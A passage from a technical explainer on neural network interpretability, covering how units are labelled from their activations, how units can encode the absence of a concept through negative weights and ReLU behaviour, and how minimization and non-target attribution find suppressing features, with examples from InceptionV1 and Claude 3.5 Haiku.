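| top 25,000 | 77% |

An image in the top 100 has on average seven to eight times the impact of a typical image, but there are so few of these images that together they account for only 1.5% of the total impact. Two labelling methods in use at the time used only the top 15 or the top 100 images. Network Dissection is slightly better in principle because its top positions can come from many images, but it still leaves out most of the activation range.

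This experiment assigns no impact to an inactive unit, so it doesn't measure how the network would behave without whatever is keeping the unit below its threshold.

A label based on a unit's highest activations also fits its weaker ones if both reflect the same concept, but sometimes they don't. Oikarinen and Weng give the example of a unit in the last block of the ResNet-50 that responds to snowmobiles, skis and sleds at its highest activations and to dogs and similar animals at lower ones. A method that used only the highest activations would miss the dogs. Another unit responds to birds throughout, though to different kinds of bird at different levels.

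La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, had already tried to find out how common such changes are. They used a clustering algorithm to sort each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, then searched for a separate three-concept formula for each range. A faster search made this practical by scoring about 130 formulas per unit instead of about 40,000.

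In the last layer of a ResNet-18, a unit's lowest activation range usually got a label such as "black OR blue OR grey". La Rosa and colleagues found the same kind of label in every range of untrained networks, so they treated it as the search's default when activations carry no specific meaning. By this standard, 93% of the lowest ranges were unspecialised, compared with 37% of the second-lowest and almost none of the top three. Higher ranges often had more specific labels than lower ones. One unit responds to streets in general at low activations and to streets in particular settings at higher ones.

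The default labels also had the highest scores. Mean IoU was 0.27 in the lowest activation range and 0.09 in the highest, because vague labels and weak activations both cover large parts of most images. An analyst who compared ranges by IoU alone would therefore conclude that the least informative range has the best explanation.

Mu and Andreas looked only at the highest activations and judged 31% of their units polysemantic. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units across all five activation ranges and judged about 85% polysemantic. They judged by eye and present the numbers only as an indication. Some increase was certain anyway, because a unit with five labels is more likely to have two that are unrelated. Still, the increase agrees with what Shabalin and Piotrowski found for weaker activations in language models.

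La Rosa and colleagues also labelled a layer without a ReLU in another classifier, DenseNet161, so the layer keeps its negative values. The default labels gathered in the middle range, around zero, where 95% of ranges were unspecialised, compared with 5% in both the most negative and the most positive ranges. Strongly negative values coincided with specific concepts about as reliably as strongly positive ones. A ReLU would set these negative values to zero, and the method would leave them unlabelled because it sorts only non-zero activations. The labels are based on overlap, so they don't show whether the concepts in the most negative range caused the negative values.

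### Ranking instead of cutting

The cut-off can be avoided altogether by comparing activations with one another. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, take every pair made up of one input with the concept and one without, and count how often the input with the concept has the higher activation:

AUC = (pairs in which the input with the concept has the higher activation) / (all such pairs)

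AUC stands for "area under the curve", which describes another way of computing the same number. An AUC of 1 means that every input with the concept outranks every input without it, and chance would give 0.5. If we treat the eight positions in the example as separate inputs, the input with the concept ranks higher in 10 of 15 pairs for lamp, an AUC of 0.67, and in 12 of 16 pairs for table, an AUC of 0.75. By this measure, table is the better label, and we don't have to choose between a cut-off of 5 and a cut-off of 2. AUC also has a standard significance test, which guards against labels that fit by chance.

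However, the ranking can't order positions whose activations the ReLU has set to 0. In the example, position 8 (a lamp) and position 7 (no lamp) both have an activation of 0, and the formula treats this tie as if position 8 had ranked lower. Their pre-activations might differ, which would settle the order. For a unit that is inactive on most inputs, a large share of the pairs can be tied at 0. Bykov and colleagues average a channel's activations over all positions of an image before ranking, which makes exact ties less common but doesn't recover the negative values that the ReLU removed.

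The analyst still has to choose how broad the label should be. With no restrictions, the method tends to pick a single narrow class, because a few very similar images are easy to rank above everything else. Bykov and colleagues therefore let the analyst set a minimum share of the dataset that the label must cover. For one unit of a ResNet-18, the label with the highest AUC, 0.96, was "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", which covers 0.3% of images. With a minimum of 0.5%, the label became recreational vehicles and trucks other than pickups, with an AUC of 0.92. With a minimum of 1%, it became public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, with an AUC of 0.82. The exclusion of pickups and cars again reflects how the unit ranks images, and doesn't necessarily mean that images of pickups or cars suppress the unit.

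Bykov and colleagues tested accuracy on the output units of classifiers, whose correct labels are known because each unit stands for one class. On three ImageNet classifiers, their method identified the right class for 73% to 87% of the units, and Network Dissection did so for about 19% to 20%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Network Dissection, which was built for maps of positions, because these output units give a single number per image. On two models that output maps, the two methods were about equally accurate, at 95% to 99%. Output units also have no ReLU, so the test doesn't show how well ranking works where most values are zero.

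### Predicting the whole range

Oikarinen and Weng went further and asked for a label that predicts the activation itself. They describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts:

predicted activation = w1·P(dog) + w2·P(pet) + …

Here P(dog) is the probability that the image shows a dog, taken either from the dataset's labels or from SigLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The method fits the weights on all the images, not just those with high activations, and keeps at most ten concepts. A unit that fires strongly for sleds and moderately for dogs can then have a large weight for sleds and a smaller one for dogs, a difference that a yes-or-no label can't express.

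To score an explanation, they had a different SigLIP model predict the unit's activations on new images from the explanation alone. For a late layer of the ResNet-50, the predictions' correlation with the real activations averaged 0.38, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method and 0.12 for Network Dissection. They also replaced the real activations in the network with the predicted ones. On a scale where always using the unit's mean activation scores 0 and a perfect prediction scores 1, their explanations scored 0.07 and the earlier ones at most about 0.02. So in 2024, even explanations fitted to the whole activation range captured little of what a unit contributed to the network.

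For ReLU units, "the whole range" means the range after the ReLU. Hesse and colleagues object that a concept that suppresses the unit then looks the same as one that merely fails to activate it. The example unit from the first section, with z = 2·x1 − 3·x2 − 1, shows the problem. Suppose each input is 1 when present and 0 when absent, and a dataset has images with only x1, images with only x2, and images with neither.

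| Image shows | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | −4 | 0 |
| neither | −1 | 0 |

A linear fit to the activations gives x1 a weight of 1 and x2 a weight of 0, so the explanation omits x2. The same fit to the pre-activations recovers the true weights of 2 and −3 and the constant of −1. If the dataset also contains images with both x1 and x2, where the activation is 0, the fit to the activations gives x2 a negative weight, because adding x2 to x1 stops the unit from firing. A full-range label can therefore reveal suppression in post-ReLU activations, but only if the dataset includes images in which the unit would have fired without the suppressing concept.

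### How often does the unit fire without the concept?

A unit's label can mislead even if the unit fires for nearly every image of the labelled concept, because it may also fire for many other things. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on ten kinds of scene and labelled the 64 units of a late layer. For each unit, they used images that reached at least 80% of its highest recorded activation as positive examples and images at or below 20% as negative ones. A logic program then searched a hierarchy of about two million classes for one that covers the positive examples and excludes the negative ones. They did not use images between 20% and 80% to choose the label.

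They checked each label on new pictures from a Google Images search for it. If at least 80% of these activated the unit, they confirmed the label, regardless of how often other pictures activated it. They call this threshold "somewhat arbitrary". The unit labelled "cross walk" passed because 89% of the pictures found with that label activated it, but so did 29% of the pictures found with other labels.

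Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, then studied these unwanted activations at four cut-offs. Each cut-off is a percentage of the highest activation recorded for the unit, and each result is the percentage of images that exceed it. They measured the rates first on Google images and then on 1,050 photographs from ADE20K, the dataset of scenes on which the classifier had been trained, after paying people to fill in missing labels. For the unit labelled "buffet", which was active on 84% of buffet pictures, the results for images without a buffet were:

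| Cut-off | Google images | ADE20K images |
|---|---|---|
| any activation | 32.7% | 40.1% |
| 20% of maximum | 12.4% | 25.8% |
| 40% of maximum | 3.7% | 9.5% |
| 60% of maximum | 0.8% | 1.8% |

A higher cut-off clearly removes most of the unwanted responses. It must also remove some of the wanted ones, but we don't know how many, because the published tables give the rate for buffet pictures only at the lowest cut-off. The cut-offs are also percentages of the highest activation, so they depend on a single image. If a new image doubled that maximum, every cut-off above zero would double too, whereas Network Dissection's threshold, set at the top 0.5% of activations, would hardly change.

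Dalal and colleagues hypothesized that the rates from Google images would be upper limits, or error margins, for other images. This was false for the buffet unit, whose ADE20K rates are higher at every cut-off. Across 33 labels and four cut-offs, the ADE20K rate was significantly lower in 72 of 132 comparisons. They then ran a second test on only the labels that had passed the first. It confirmed the trend, but selecting the labels this way made that outcome very likely. One entry on their list of confirmed margins has a higher rate on ADE20K (3.8%) than on Google images (2.9%).

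They also interpret the margin as the chance that a detection is wrong, which is a different quantity. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images show a buffet. At the 20% cut-off, the unit responds to 12.4% of the other 950, or about 118 images. Even if it responded to all 50 buffets, about 70% of its responses would be false alarms. The chance that a detection is wrong depends on how common buffets are, which the non-target rate doesn't account for.

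Requiring several units to be active at once reduces false alarms without raising the cut-off. One unit labelled "skyscraper" was active on 99% of skyscraper pictures and 55% of other pictures. Three such units were all active on 95% of skyscraper pictures and 29% of the others. For a group of four, the figures were 81% and 13%.

Das, Dalal and Hitzler (2025), in *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*, applied the same procedure to a small classifier that sorts news into four topics. They used the same limits of 80% and 20% to label 64 ReLU units, of which 53 yielded a testable label. GPT-4 wrote 20 sentences with each unit's concepts and 20 without them, and Das and colleagues tested the labels on one half of the sentences and then on the other. They counted a unit as responding only when its activation exceeded 80% of its maximum, a much stricter standard than in the work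 on images. Of the 53 units, 31 passed on the first half, and 25 of those passed again on the second.

Each test uses ten sentences of each kind, so one sentence changes a rate by ten percentage points. Several units also share the label "iraq, gaza_strip, baghdad", and one of the four topics is world news, so these units may respond to world news in general. Finding out would require testing them on sentences about other countries.

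## How can a unit respond to the absence of a feature?

A unit can fire because something is missing. InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, contains a unit that detects black-and-white images. Almost all of its large weights are negative and come from colour detectors in the layer below. Judging by these weights, a picture of nearly anything could make the unit fire, as long as it has little colour. Das and colleagues, however, counted it as an error when a unit fired on sentences without its labelled concept, and the earlier tests on images used the same rule.

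### A definition based on adding a concept

Hesse and colleagues define such responses by comparing two inputs that differ only in whether they contain a certain concept. Let C be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, let x be the rest of the input, and let f be the unit's activation. The unit encodes the absence of the concept in the context x if:

f(x, C = 1) < f(x, C = 0)

A unit responds to the absence of a concept only if adding the concept, while everything else stays the same, lowers the unit's activation. Lower activation on photographs that contain the concept is not enough. A car detector probably fires less on beach photographs than on street photographs, but only because beaches have fewer cars. Adding sand to a street photograph without covering a car might not affect the unit.

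The definition applies to one context at a time, so a unit can encode a concept's absence in one image but not in another. The definition also sets no minimum size for the drop.

### A negative weight and a positive potential

Hesse and colleagues construct a unit that responds to the absence of a concept, which proves that networks can contain such units. They start from a layer in which every unit detects the presence of one or more concepts, because if a unit there already encoded an absence, there would be nothing left to prove. A unit in the next layer has a negative weight on the concept's detector, so the concept lowers its pre-activation. The unit also needs a positive potential, which keeps it active when the concept is missing. Otherwise it would output zero whether or not the concept was present.

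A short calculation shows how the two parts interact. Let p be the sum of everything else that enters the unit's pre-activation, including the bias. If the negative weight has size k and the detector outputs s, then:

z = p − k·s

When p is above zero, the unit outputs p without the concept and max(0, p − k·s) with it. The concept therefore lowers the output by k·s, but never by more than p, however large the negative weight is. When p is zero or less, the output is zero either way.

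### The same weights with a different bias

The example unit from the first section, z = 2·x1 − 3·x2 − 1, has a negative weight on x2, but its pre-activation is −1 when both inputs are zero. Changing only the bias, from −1 to +1, gives a unit that is active at rest:

z = 2·x1 − 3·x2 + 1

| Input (x1, x2) | z with bias +1 | Output with bias +1 | z with bias −1 | Output with bias −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
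| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | −2 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

With a bias of +1, x2 alone lowers the output from 1 to 0. With a bias of −1, the output is already 0 when neither input is present, so x2 changes it only when x1 is also present.

If each input can only be 0 or 1, the unit with bias +1 fires exactly when x2 is absent (NOT x2), and the unit with bias −1 fires exactly when x1 is present and x2 is absent (x1 AND NOT x2). The two units have the same weights, so an analyst who reads only the weights can't tell which function a unit computes.

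The most activating inputs don't distinguish the units either, because they are the same for both. The units differ at (0, 0), where one outputs 1 and the other outputs 0. Such an input is hard to make for images. Even a black image may not be empty, because black pixels in natural images can carry meaning, as Hesse and colleagues point out when discussing earlier work on handwritten digits.

"NOT x2" describes when the unit with bias +1 fires, but not how strongly. When x2 is absent, the unit outputs 3 if x1 is present and 1 if it isn't, so its output also depends on x1. If x1 can be larger than 1, the unit can fire even when x2 is present. At (2, 1), its pre-activation is 4 − 3 + 1 = 2.

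### Where the potential comes from

Hesse and colleagues describe three sources of positive potential. The first is the bias. The second is another concept in the layer below, such as x1 for the unit with bias −1. Their two small demonstration networks, one for detecting motion and one for detecting green pixels, have no biases and rely on this second source. The third is an average over the layer below, which the unit can learn by giving many earlier units small positive weights.

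These sources differ in how well they withstand sparse inputs, in which few features are present. A bias doesn't depend on the input at all, so it works even if every other feature is missing. A potential from a single other concept disappears whenever that concept does. An average is in between. Suppose a unit reads ten earlier units, each of which outputs 0 or 1. One of them is x2, and m is the average of all ten:

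z = 4·m − 2·x2

| Other earlier units that are active | Output without x2 | Output with x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

When five other units are active, x2 lowers the unit's output by 1.6. When only one is active, x2 still reduces the output to zero, but from a lower starting value. When none is active, the unit outputs zero whether or not x2 is present, so it no longer encodes the absence of x2.

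Hesse and colleagues add that features present in nearly all of the data, such as typical backgrounds, can supply a stable potential up to a certain level of sparsity. They expect this to be enough for natural images, which are dense, and argue that the same holds for language models. Tables of data are often much sparser, but they can record absences explicitly, for example with separate columns for "smoker" and "non-smoker". A unit can then respond to the absence of smoking with a positive weight on "non-smoker" instead of a negative weight on "smoker".

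### Suppression through normalization

A concept can also suppress a unit that it has no negative connection to. Hesse and colleagues describe a layer in which the concept's detector has positive connections to every unit except one. If the network then normalizes the layer, rescaling each value relative to the others, the remaining unit's value falls when the concept is present.

Suppose a layer has four units with a value of 2 each, and normalization divides each value by the total, so each becomes 2/8, or 0.25. If a concept adds 2 to three of the units, the total rises to 14, and the fourth unit falls to 2/14, or about 0.14, although its weighted sum is still 2. By the definition, the normalized unit encodes the concept's absence, but inspecting the weights leading into it would not show this.

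Attribution graphs for language models can also omit this route. Ameisen and colleagues hold the normalization denominators constant when they compute the arrows between features, so that one feature's effect on another is linear. In the example, the denominator is the total, and holding it at 8 would leave the fourth unit at 0.25. A feature that suppresses another only by raising the denominator therefore has no arrow to it.

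### What counts as a concept?

In Hesse and colleagues' formal definition, a concept can be any family of inputs with a common effect on the unit, which is broader than the ordinary sense of something like "dog snout". They also assume, for practical purposes, that these inputs share a meaning, because this makes the results easier to interpret.

The definition is therefore very easy to satisfy, since one could collect all the patterns that lower a unit's activation and call the collection a concept. Half of the learned weights in a typical deep network are negative, according to *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, so almost every unit beyond the first layer should have some earlier units that lower its activation. Saying only that a unit encodes the absence of something is thus not very informative. An informative claim is that the unit encodes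 the absence of a particular concept, which the analyst can describe without referring to the unit, and that the concept's presence lowers the activation by a large amount in many contexts.

A negative weight is one way to satisfy the definition, but the definition also covers units that have no negative weights and that nobody would normally describe in terms of absence. For example, a unit might have a single positive weight on brightness. Adding a shadow to the image lowers the unit's activation, so by this definition it encodes the absence of shadows, even though the network may have no shadow detector.

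Adding a shadow to a photograph changes the rest of the image by replacing bright pixels with dark ones, but adding any object also replaces pixels, because each pixel has only one value. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition describes an idealized intervention, which experiments on natural images can only approximate. If the added concept covers what was exciting the unit, the activation falls without any inhibition, so an experiment needs a control that covers the same area with something else.

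### Before or after the ReLU?

The definition doesn't specify whether a unit's activation is its value before or after the ReLU. For the unit with bias −1, when x1 is absent, adding x2 lowers the pre-activation from −1 to −4 but leaves the output at 0. The unit therefore encodes the absence of x2 if activation means the pre-activation, but not if it means the output.

When a unit's output falls, its pre-activation must have fallen too, but a fall in the pre-activation lowers the output only if the unit was active to begin with. In the example unit, x2 lowers the pre-activation by 3 regardless of x1 and the bias. Judged by pre-activation, the units with bias +1 and −1 therefore both encode the absence of x2 in every context, and the distinction between "x2 is missing" and "x1 without x2" disappears. Judged by output, the unit with bias +1 still encodes the absence of x2 in every context, but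 the unit with bias −1 does so only when x1 is above 0.5.

Hesse and colleagues seem to mean the pre-activation, since they use it when they extend the definition beyond single units and when they search for suppressing inputs. The pre-activation is a sensible choice for finding out what a unit's negative weights respond to, but it doesn't show that the suppression affects later layers, which receive only the output. If x1 and x2 never occurred together in the data, the negative weight of the unit with bias −1 would never change the unit's output, so setting that weight to zero would not change the network's results.

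It is best to report both the unit's pre-activation and its output. If the pre-activation falls and the output stays at zero, the concept suppresses the unit but does not affect later layers through it on that input. The concept may still have an effect on another input, where something else excites the unit.

### From units to directions

Concepts may lie along combinations of units instead of matching single ones. Hesse and colleagues extend the definition to this case. Let z(x) be the list of a layer's pre-activations on the input x, and let v be a direction, given as a list of the same size with length 1. The activation along v multiplies the matching entries and adds them up:

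a_v(x) = ⟨v, z(x)⟩

The direction v encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept lowers a_v. A single unit is the special case where v is 1 for that unit and 0 elsewhere.

In the two-unit network from the second section, adding x2 at a strength of 1 lowers unit A's pre-activation by 3 and raises unit B's by 1. The change along a direction (v1, v2) is −3·v1 + v2. For the direction halfway between the two units, about (0.71, 0.71), the change is about −1.41. This direction therefore encodes the absence of x2, even though x2 raises unit B's pre-activation.

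The activation along the opposite direction, (−0.71, −0.71), rises by 1.41, so that direction encodes the presence of x2. In general, if adding a concept changes a layer's pre-activations, it lowers the activation along half of all directions and raises it along the other half, except for directions at right angles to the change. Reversing the sign of a direction that encodes a concept's presence gives a direction that encodes its absence, so such a direction exists for every concept the layer responds to.

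A single unit's ReLU determines which sign counts as active, but an arbitrary direction needs something else to determine this, such as a later unit that takes the direction as input with a positive weight, or a sparse autoencoder latent that fires on one side of it. Otherwise, "this direction encodes the absence of lamps" and "the opposite direction encodes the presence of lamps" describe the same fact.

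Hesse and colleagues argue that polysemantic units don't undermine the definition. Such a unit may encode the presence of some concepts and the absence of others, related or not, so a full description of it is longer.

### Inhibition between detectors in InceptionV1

The clearest examples of these mechanisms in a trained image classifier come from close study of InceptionV1's weights. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes a family of units in an early layer that detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each unit responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover all orientations. They receive input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer.

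Each connection is a convolution with a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each relative position. The weights along the shape of the curve are strongly positive when the earlier and later detectors have similar orientations, and negative when their orientations are opposed. The later detector therefore adds evidence for its own curve and subtracts evidence for an opposing one.

The published grids are approximations. The network compresses the earlier layer into a small number of channels, applies a ReLU, and then applies the five-by-five weights. Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights together, which ignores the ReLU. They also rebuilt the curve detectors by setting all the weights by hand, and report that the result closely resembles the originals. This supports their account as a whole but doesn't isolate the contribution of the negative weights.

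In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined one curve detector, unit 3b:379, across the dataset. Its average pre-activation is about −200, and it fires in only 11% of cases. Images with pre-activations near zero tend to show straight lines or no arcs, though some show curves about 45 degrees away from the unit's preferred orientation. The most negative values come from curves more than 45 degrees away.

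Opposing curves produce the lowest values of all, which would be unexplained if they merely failed to excite the unit. Together with the negative weights, this is good evidence that they suppress it. Comparing these images isn't a direct test of the definition, because they differ in more than their curves.

Clear curves are rare in photographs, yet the unit is inactive in 89% of cases, so the absence of an opposing curve isn't enough to make it fire. Like the example unit with bias −1, it fires when one curve is present and the other is absent. In most places, the pre-activation is already negative, so an opposing curve would lower it further without changing the output.

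The black-and-white detector is more like the unit with bias +1. It roughly computes "NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR …)". A simple version with two colour detectors is z = 1 − 3·c1 − 3·c2, where either colour at a strength of 1 turns the unit off. In the real unit, nearly all the large weights are negative and the earlier ReLU units never output negative numbers, so its activation has to come from the bias or from many small positive weights. An analyst who saw only its most activating images could reasonably say that it detects the presence of greyscale. The weights show that the network does this by checking for the absence of colours.

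Units can also suppress each other. InceptionV1 has two parallel pathways for dog heads, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right. Olah and colleagues found that the pathways inhibit each other at each step over three layers, after which other units respond to a head in either direction. If l and r are the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, a simplified version is:

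L = max(0, l − r)

R = max(0, r − l)

combined = L + R

Here L responds to a left-facing head without a right-facing one, and R responds to the reverse. The combined output is 1 when there is evidence for only one head (for example, l = 1 and r = 0) and 0 when there is equal evidence for both. This is XOR, "one or the other but not both", and Olah and colleagues say that the real circuit has some XOR-like properties. It can't be a pure XOR, because eyes, snouts and fur also affect the later units without passing through the two pathways. This account is based on reading the weights, and Olah and colleagues left testing it by editing those weights for later work.

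Inhibition can also work by removing a source of excitation. The curve detectors respond slightly to short lines perpendicular to the curve, like the teeth of a comb, and nobody has firmly established why. Early edge detectors are inhibited by lines at right angles to their edge. One hypothesis of Cammarata and colleagues is that lines parallel to the curve would therefore inhibit the detectors of the perpendicular lines, and the curve detector would lose the excitation it gets from them. This would help the curve detector distinguish a single curve from a repeating texture.

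Inhibition that works by silencing an excitatory input has an upper limit. If a curve detector has a weight of 2 on a line detector whose output is 1, silencing the line detector lowers the curve detector's pre-activation by 2, no matter how strong the parallel lines are. With a direct weight of −3 on the parallel lines, the pre-activation would fall by 3 at a strength of 1 and by 15 at a strength of 5.

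Hesse and colleagues consider the circuits in *Zoom In* close to their own account but call the findings anecdotal because they concern a few small circuits. The examples show that trained networks contain this kind of inhibition, but a few chosen circuits can't show how common it is.

### A default that known names switch off

The best-known example in language models is the group of "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for known people and known answers suppress them. The definition applies fairly directly to these features. Ameisen and colleagues explain that a feature's pre-activation in an attribution graph is the sum of its incoming arrows, which can be positive or negative. A positive potential is then a set of positive arrows, and a suppressing concept is a feature whose arrow is negative.

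When a user asks Haiku which sport the invented Michael Batkin plays, it apologizes and says it can't find a record of him. The "can't answer" features receive positive input from features that fire on almost any message in a human-assistant conversation, and from features for unfamiliar names, which seem to be active by default whenever a name appears. For Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive or weaker, and the graph shows negative input from features for known entities and known answers.

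The positive input here comes from another concept, the conversation format. Because that format is present in every conversation, it works much like a positive bias there, and the features respond to the lack of a known answer. Plain text doesn't provide this input. When Haiku continued the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball" and didn't apologize. This fits the explanation, although the model may also treat the two formats differently for other reasons.

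Replacing Batkin with Jordan removes one name as well as adding another, so it isn't quite the intervention that the definition requires. Activating the known-answer features while the model processes the question about Batkin comes closer, because the prompt stays the same. Doing this weakened the "can't answer" features, and the model named a seemingly random sport. Suppressing the known-answer features in the Jordan prompt sometimes led to words that express uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical".

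Activating the unfamiliar-name features in the Jordan prompt was not enough to make the model decline to answer. Interesting effects tended to require changes much larger than the features' normal activations, so the known circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

The same circuit may explain some invented answers. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Several known-answer and known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and they gave negative input to the "can't answer" features. Suppressing the known-answer and known-entity features strongly enough made the "can't answer" features more active and eventually made the model decline. The model apparently recognized Karpathy's name without having the answer, and recognizing the name was enough to suppress the "can't answer"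 features.

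## How can the features that suppress a unit be found?

The researchers who traced the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku already suspected that familiar names suppress them, so they knew which prompts to compare. For most units, an analyst has no such hypothesis and must start the search from the unit alone. Hesse and colleagues propose two ways to do this, each a small change to a standard tool. One is to look for the inputs that drive a unit lowest instead of highest. The other is to compute attribution for a class on images of other classes.

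### Why the standard tools miss suppression

The attribution method in most of their experiments is Integrated Gradients, which compares an input x with a neutral baseline x′, often an all-black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the slope of the chosen value along the way:

score of input i = (xi − x′i) × (average slope with respect to xi between x′ and x)

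The scores add up to the difference between the values at x and x′. For the pre-activation of the example unit from the first section, z = 2·x1 − 3·x2 − 1, a baseline of zero gives the same scores as before, 2·x1 and −3·x2.

As the first section showed, x2 gets a negative score only if it is in the input, and maximization removes it. A photograph of an Irish setter contains no spaniel snout to score, even if the network's "Irish setter" output depends heavily on the absence of one. Analysts usually compute attribution for a class on images of that class, which are the least likely to contain features that suppress that class's output.

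### Searching for the lowest pre-activation

Feature visualization through minimization is a search for the input that gives a unit its lowest pre-activation. To do this with a dataset, the analyst runs every image, or every patch cut from the images, through the network and looks at the few with the lowest pre-activations. Hesse and colleagues cut square patches from ImageNet photographs by moving a window 16 pixels at a time, and kept the eight patches with the lowest pre-activations for each channel. Of the four inputs in the first section's table, this search would return (0, 1), where only x2 is present and the example unit's pre-activation is −4.

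The other way is to optimize the input as in maximization, but with steps that lower the pre-activation. For the example unit, whose slopes are 2 and −3, subtracting 0.1 times the slopes moves the input from (1, 1) to (0.8, 1.3) and lowers the pre-activation from −2 to −3.3. Further steps continue to decrease x1 and increase x2.

Both the dataset search and the optimizer must use the value before the ReLU. After the ReLU, all inactive inputs have an output of zero, so a dataset search can't rank them. An optimizer that starts at (1, 1) doesn't move, because the slope of the output is zero there. If it starts at (2, 0), where the unit is active, it passes through (1.8, 0.3) and (1.6, 0.6) and stops at (1.4, 0.9), as soon as the output reaches zero. The result still contains more x1 than x2, so it would be a poor example of what suppresses the unit.

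The analyst should compare a unit's lowest pre-activation with its value on a neutral input, because even a unit with no negative weights has a lowest value, which occurs when the input doesn't excite it. The example unit has a pre-activation of −1 when both inputs are zero, so a value of −4 is evidence of suppression, but a value of −1 would not be.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) already described minimization in *Feature Visualization*, where they mention that optimization can produce "a very negative example" of a feature as well as a very positive one. They included negative examples to show a wider range of what a unit responds to. Hesse and colleagues say that earlier work didn't connect minimization with absent concepts.

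Features that suppress a unit can be found by searching a dataset or by optimizing an image. If the photographs that lower a unit's value most all show a certain dog on grass, a dataset search can't show whether the dog or the grass is responsible. Optimization separates the cause from what merely occurs alongside it, but without constraints it fills the image with high-frequency noise that never occurs in photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe several remedies, such as penalizing fine detail or requiring the image to keep its effect when shifted slightly. A generative model can make the result look realistic, but then it is unclear which parts of the picture come from the unit and which from the generator. These problems are discussed for maximization, but they apply to minimization too.

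Minimizing a unit's activation also doesn't show whether the suppressing feature ever occurs together with something that excites the unit, so Hamblin and colleagues doubt that least activating images are informative.

### Scoring a class on images of other classes

Non-target attribution looks for what suppresses a class t by applying the usual attribution method to images of other classes. The analyst computes the attribution for t's output on each image and looks for regions with negative scores. If the example unit were the output for t, a typical image of t might be (2, 0), where the scores are 4 for x1 and 0 for x2. On an image of another class, such as (0, 1), the scores are 0 and −3, and the negative score identifies x2 as a feature that suppresses t.

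The same method works for a unit inside the network, using inputs on which the unit is inactive. The scores must again be computed for the pre-activation, because an inactive unit's output has a gradient of zero.

For a classifier, the value to score should be the logit, which is a class's output before the softmax function turns all the outputs into probabilities that sum to one. Suppose the logit for "dog" is 2 and the logit for "cat" is 0. The softmax gives "dog" a probability of 0.88. If a cat enters the picture and raises the "cat" logit to 2, the probability of "dog" drops to 0.5, although the "dog" logit hasn't changed. This suppression comes from normalization and affects every class in every softmax classifier. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) describes it in a photograph of a dog and a cat, where the region with the cat received a low score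 for "dog" because of the softmax. A negative score for the "dog" logit is more informative, because it means that the cat lowers the evidence for "dog" itself.

Many attribution methods are unsuitable for finding features that suppress a unit. The saliency maps that Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* use the absolute value of the gradient, which drops the sign. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) reports that guided backpropagation and Deconvnet produce nearly identical maps for different classes on the same image. Deep Taylor decomposition gave scores of zero everywhere for some classes with negative logits. A class often has a negative logit on images of other classes, so this method would return a blank map in many of the cases that matter most.

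Hesse and colleagues point out that non-target attribution also has a precedent in targeted adversarial attacks. The attacker computes the gradient for a class the image doesn't belong to and uses it to alter the pixels until the network predicts that class. The computation is much the same, but the attacker wants to change the prediction and doesn't need to interpret the gradient.

### What the two searches cost

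One pass through the network gives the pre-activations of all units in a layer, so a single sweep of the dataset finds the least activating images for every unit. Searching patches takes longer, because a square image 224 pixels wide has 144 positions for a 48-pixel window that moves 16 pixels at a time. One search still covers every unit.

Non-target attribution needs a separate map for each pair of an image and a target, and Integrated Gradients computes the gradient at many points for each map. Covering the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take 50,000 maps with one target per image, and 50 million with all 1,000 classes as targets. Using the 2,048 channels in the last layer before the output of a ResNet-50 as targets would take about 102 million.

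Hesse and colleagues therefore use minimization to choose the photographs. For each of the 2,048 channels, they found the ten least activating patches and computed attribution only on the photographs containing them. This takes about 20,000 maps, one five-thousandth of the full number. As a control, they used ten random photographs per channel. The average negative attribution was 178.25 on the selected photographs and 112.44 on the random ones.

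The shortcut finds images with more suppression, but part of the difference follows from the selection. Integrated Gradients scores add up to the channel's value minus its value at the baseline, so photographs chosen for low values should tend to have more negative scores. The figure for random photographs is also high, at 63% of the figure for the selected ones. Hesse and colleagues say this could be because random photographs also contain suppressing features or because Integrated Gradients is noisy. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, so a negative region on a single photograph is by itself weak evidence of a suppressing feature.

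### A motion detector with known weights

Testing the two searches requires a network whose suppressing feature is known in advance. The first test uses a small network that Hesse and colleagues built by hand, based on the Hassenstein–Reichardt detector, a model of how insects see motion. In the fruit fly, certain neurons fire for rightward motion and are inhibited by leftward motion. An approaching predator takes up more of the fly's view as it nears, which produces motion in several directions at once. The inhibition lets the fly distinguish this from simple rightward motion.

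The network receives two consecutive frames of a video. Its first layer compares neighbouring pixels across the frames and has one channel for rightward motion and one for leftward motion, each with a ReLU. The second layer combines the channels into two outputs, which the network averages over all positions. There are no biases:

first output = right − left

second output = 0.5·right + 0.5·left

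The first output should win for a video with only rightward motion, and the second for a video with motion in both directions. If each motion has a strength of 1 when present, the outputs are:

| Motion in the video | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
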